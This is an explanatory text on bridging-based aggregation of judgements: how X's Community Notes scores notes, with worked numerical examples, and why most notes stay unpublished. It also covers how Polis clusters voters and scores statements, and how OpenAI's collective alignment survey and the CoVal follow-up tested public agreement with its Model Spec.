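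Someone who wants only fair terms of cooperation can leave the question of moral truth open. In political philosophy, supporters of "public reason" hold that a government may use force only on principles that all its citizens could reasonably accept. Developers might apply this idea by letting each parent choose between direct and cautious replies, so that neither group imposes its preference on the other. This isn't possible when one rule has to bind everybody, as when a court decides whether it may convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. A survey or deliberative poll can show which rules people do accept, but deciding which ones they could reasonably accept takes a moral judgement, on which people may also disagree.

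## Deployed systems: finding judgements that hold across opposed groups

Some online systems search for judgements that opponents already share, whereas deliberative polls bring opponents together and measure what they still disagree about. The largest of these online systems is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X aims to show a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

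### How Community Notes scores a note

X codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, introduced the formula that predicts each one:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

Leniency is a rater's tendency to call notes helpful regardless of their content. Each rater and each note also has a position on a line. A program learns these positions from the ratings alone, much as a reward-feature model learns its features, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. The product of a rater's position and a note's position is positive if both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

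Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a position of +1 or −1. Twelve raters from one side and four from the other judge two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average from the 12 raters at +1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Average from the 4 raters at −1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average of all 16 ratings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Note's position | 0 | 0.5 |

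For note B, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller side. A simple average would rank the notes equally, because it gives the larger side three times the weight of the smaller side.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that, to be published, a note currently needs a general helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a position less than 0.5 from zero. It must also pass other checks, such as having sufficiently more "helpful" ratings than "not helpful" ones. Note A clears both cut-offs and note B fails both. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that a note with a general helpfulness of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful. Notes in between "need more ratings".

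The general term is an attempt at transfer, since it should predict how raters on either side will receive the note after the formula accounts for their positions. The note's position helps with detection. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) uses it to measure how polarised a note's ratings are, without anyone having to state their party, age or religion. The position does not show whether the two sides disagree about facts or values.

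General helpfulness is closer to an average of the two sides' ratings than to a guarantee that each side found a note helpful. If one side gave a note an average of 1 and the other gave it 0.25, its general helpfulness would be 0.425 and its position 0.375. With enough ratings, the note would pass both cut-offs even though most of one side disliked it, and only the additional checks could stop it. A rule that protected the worst-off group would use the lower average, 0.25.

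X has kept this core model and added to it. Since July 2025, outside developers' AI systems have been able to write notes, which human users still rate. In late 2025, X added a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which scores notes after the core model does and can publish them with fewer ratings. X also has separate models for some topics and groups of users, but each still places people on a single line.

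### Why most notes stay hidden

X publishes about 9% of notes, and Meta, which adopted a version of the algorithm in 2025, reports 6%. These low rates do not establish that people are divided over the unpublished notes.

The fitting procedure pulls every note's general helpfulness towards zero, a form of partial pooling. Laprevotte calculates that this is equivalent to starting each note with about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. A note with an average rating of 0.75 from equal numbers on both sides, as in the example, would still need 24 ratings to reach 0.40. This helps prevent a note from being published because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also holds back good notes that few people see.

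Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have reached it if they had kept receiving ratings of the same quality. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no ratings from qualifying raters after their first day.

One proposed rule publishes a note when the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published, counting support and opposition separately on each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. Raters sampled from the population graded them about as highly as the notes that only X's rule published. Many hidden notes therefore seem to lack ratings rather than agreement.

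The same problem affects small language communities. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found in *Two Fault Lines* that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script and 10.9% of all notes with enough ratings to analyse. But a typical Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After adjusting for this, they estimated a Greek publication rate of 11.7%. Only Hindi, of the ten language communities they examined, remained below the overall rate after the adjustment.

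In a 2024 experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found that people on the left and the right trusted community notes more than simple warnings that a post was misleading. The notes explained what was wrong with the post and the warnings did not, so people may have trusted the notes because of the explanation rather than because opposed raters had agreed on them. Comparing published notes with equally detailed notes that only one side liked would test whether the bridging rule itself increases trust.

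### Who chooses to rate

Most raters choose which notes to rate. Laprevotte cites research showing that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with, which can make a note look more divisive than it is.

Suppose that if everyone rated a note, one side would give it an average of 0.9 and the other would split evenly between 1 and 0. With the same overall mean as before, the note's general helpfulness would be 0.5 and its position 0.2. If only the users who would give it 0 rate it on the second side, that side's average falls from 0.5 to 0. The note's general helpfulness then falls to 0.25 and its position moves to 0.45, so it no longer qualifies, even though no one's opinion has changed. Asking a random sample of users to rate the note would correct the error.

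Selective participation also shapes the line, because the program fits the line to the ratings it has. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the most active 10% of raters supplied 61.5% of ratings. If these raters mostly rate notes about elections, the line will mostly describe disagreements about elections. Infrequent raters have less influence, and the fitting procedure pulls their positions towards zero. A rater near the middle may therefore be a moderate or someone who has rated few notes.

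Some raters also act together. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a channel on the messaging app Telegram that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had qualified as helpful within about three hours, and it lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but doesn't prove it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that moderation by consensus also puts pressure on minority raters to follow the majority. If they do, some of the apparent agreement comes from that pressure and not from what people think.

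### Disagreements that do not fit on one line

X keeps a single dimension to avoid overfitting (learning chance patterns that don't recur). Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough by refitting the core model with different numbers of dimensions and predicting ratings they had held back.

| Dimensions | Typical error on the 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
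| 3 | 0.289 |

Adding a second dimension clearly improves prediction, and adding a third barely does. Prediction is the right test because a program will find dimensions in any data. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, the two-dimensional model still divided the variation about equally between its dimensions, but it predicted no better than a model with no dimensions.

They interpret the first dimension as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. The second label is tentative because they inferred it from the topics of the notes and didn't ask raters about trust. Part of the second dimension may instead reflect region or language.

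Andreou and Sirivianos learned raters' positions from notes on eight topics, using none about COVID or Ukraine, and then predicted ratings on those two subjects. The second dimension improved these predictions more than the first did, so it captures something about raters that carries over to new topics. However, all the raters had contributed to the original fit, so the test did not measure transfer to new people.

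Notes that left and right rate similarly can still divide people on the second dimension, and X rarely publishes those that do. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second dimension and 11.7% of the most divisive. Adding that dimension to X's model would not get the divisive notes published under the current rule, because their general helpfulness is low in the two-dimensional version too. But it would show that they have strong support at one end of the second dimension, whereas the one-dimensional model makes them look mildly unpopular with everyone.

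A note's score can hide a small minority's objections. Suppose 5% of raters on each side reject note A because it misdescribes their religion. Each side's average falls from 0.75 to about 0.71, and the note's general helpfulness falls from 0.55 to 0.51, while its position stays at 0. With enough ratings, X would still publish the note as one that both sides like, and its score would not show that an entire religious group had rejected it. A second dimension would help only if that group also differed from other raters on many other notes.

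### Polis

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, lets the participants supply the statements. They write short opinions and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The Taiwanese government's consultations on regulating Uber used it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how it turns the votes into groups:

1. The program codes the votes as +1, −1 and 0, and fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.
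2. It reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
3. It divides the map into between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates them best.

Polis then scores each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agrees with it. If 60% of each of two groups agree, the statement scores 0.36. If 95% of one group and 25% of the other agree, the average is still 60%, but the score falls to 0.24. Strong support in one group can't easily make up for opposition in another, so this score protects a dissenting group better than an average would. A group of 20 also counts as much as a group of 2,000.

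The scores depend on how many groups the program finds. If 80% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores from different consultations aren't comparable.

The groups also need checking, because the program always finds at least two and would divide even people who had voted at random. Asking the groups to vote on new statements would show whether the division was real, since a division that arose by chance would not predict the new votes.

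Polis chooses which statements participants see. It picks them semi-randomly, favouring those that are new, attract agreement or help to place people on the map. This removes one kind of selection that affects Community Notes, but people still decide whether to join and when to stop. Anyone who stops early would appear close to the centre because Polis fills in their missing votes, so it moves them outwards. For someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements, it doubles their distance from the centre.

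### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

AI developers have also looked for shared judgements. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, around a third of them in the United States. All participants could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

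OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement may overstate support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model ranked replies. The model might have matched people's choices even without the Spec. Having the model rank the replies again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement depended on it.

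OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to preferences "shared across the crowd", and reviewed them internally. Unlike Polis, it did not first divide participants into opposed groups and require support from each. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic. It did not adopt two other proposals that had substantial support. One was for more political content tailored to particular audiences, where OpenAI cited the risk of mass political targeting. The other was for erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more research and product work. Neither decision was due to disagreement among participants, and OpenAI left how to handle such disagreement to later research.

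A follow-up shows how disagreements can disappear when researchers summarise them. In the same survey, participants had rated and written criteria for a good reply to each request. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a full list of about 15 criteria per request and a core list of up to four that were highly rated and compatible. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants' criteria called for relevant Islamic context, while others called for no religious commentary unless the user asked. The core list includes neither. It does include discussing gender equality, although another criterion would have limited the reply to economics. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core list often favours the dominant views among participants.

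They then scored new replies against the criteria and asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank the replies. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. They predicted individual choices less well, with the higher-scoring reply winning slightly more than 60% of comparisons for returning and new participants alike. The criteria therefore transferred to new people, but the newcomers came from 31 countries, with fewer than ten per country on average. That is too few to tell whether the criteria worked equally well in each country.
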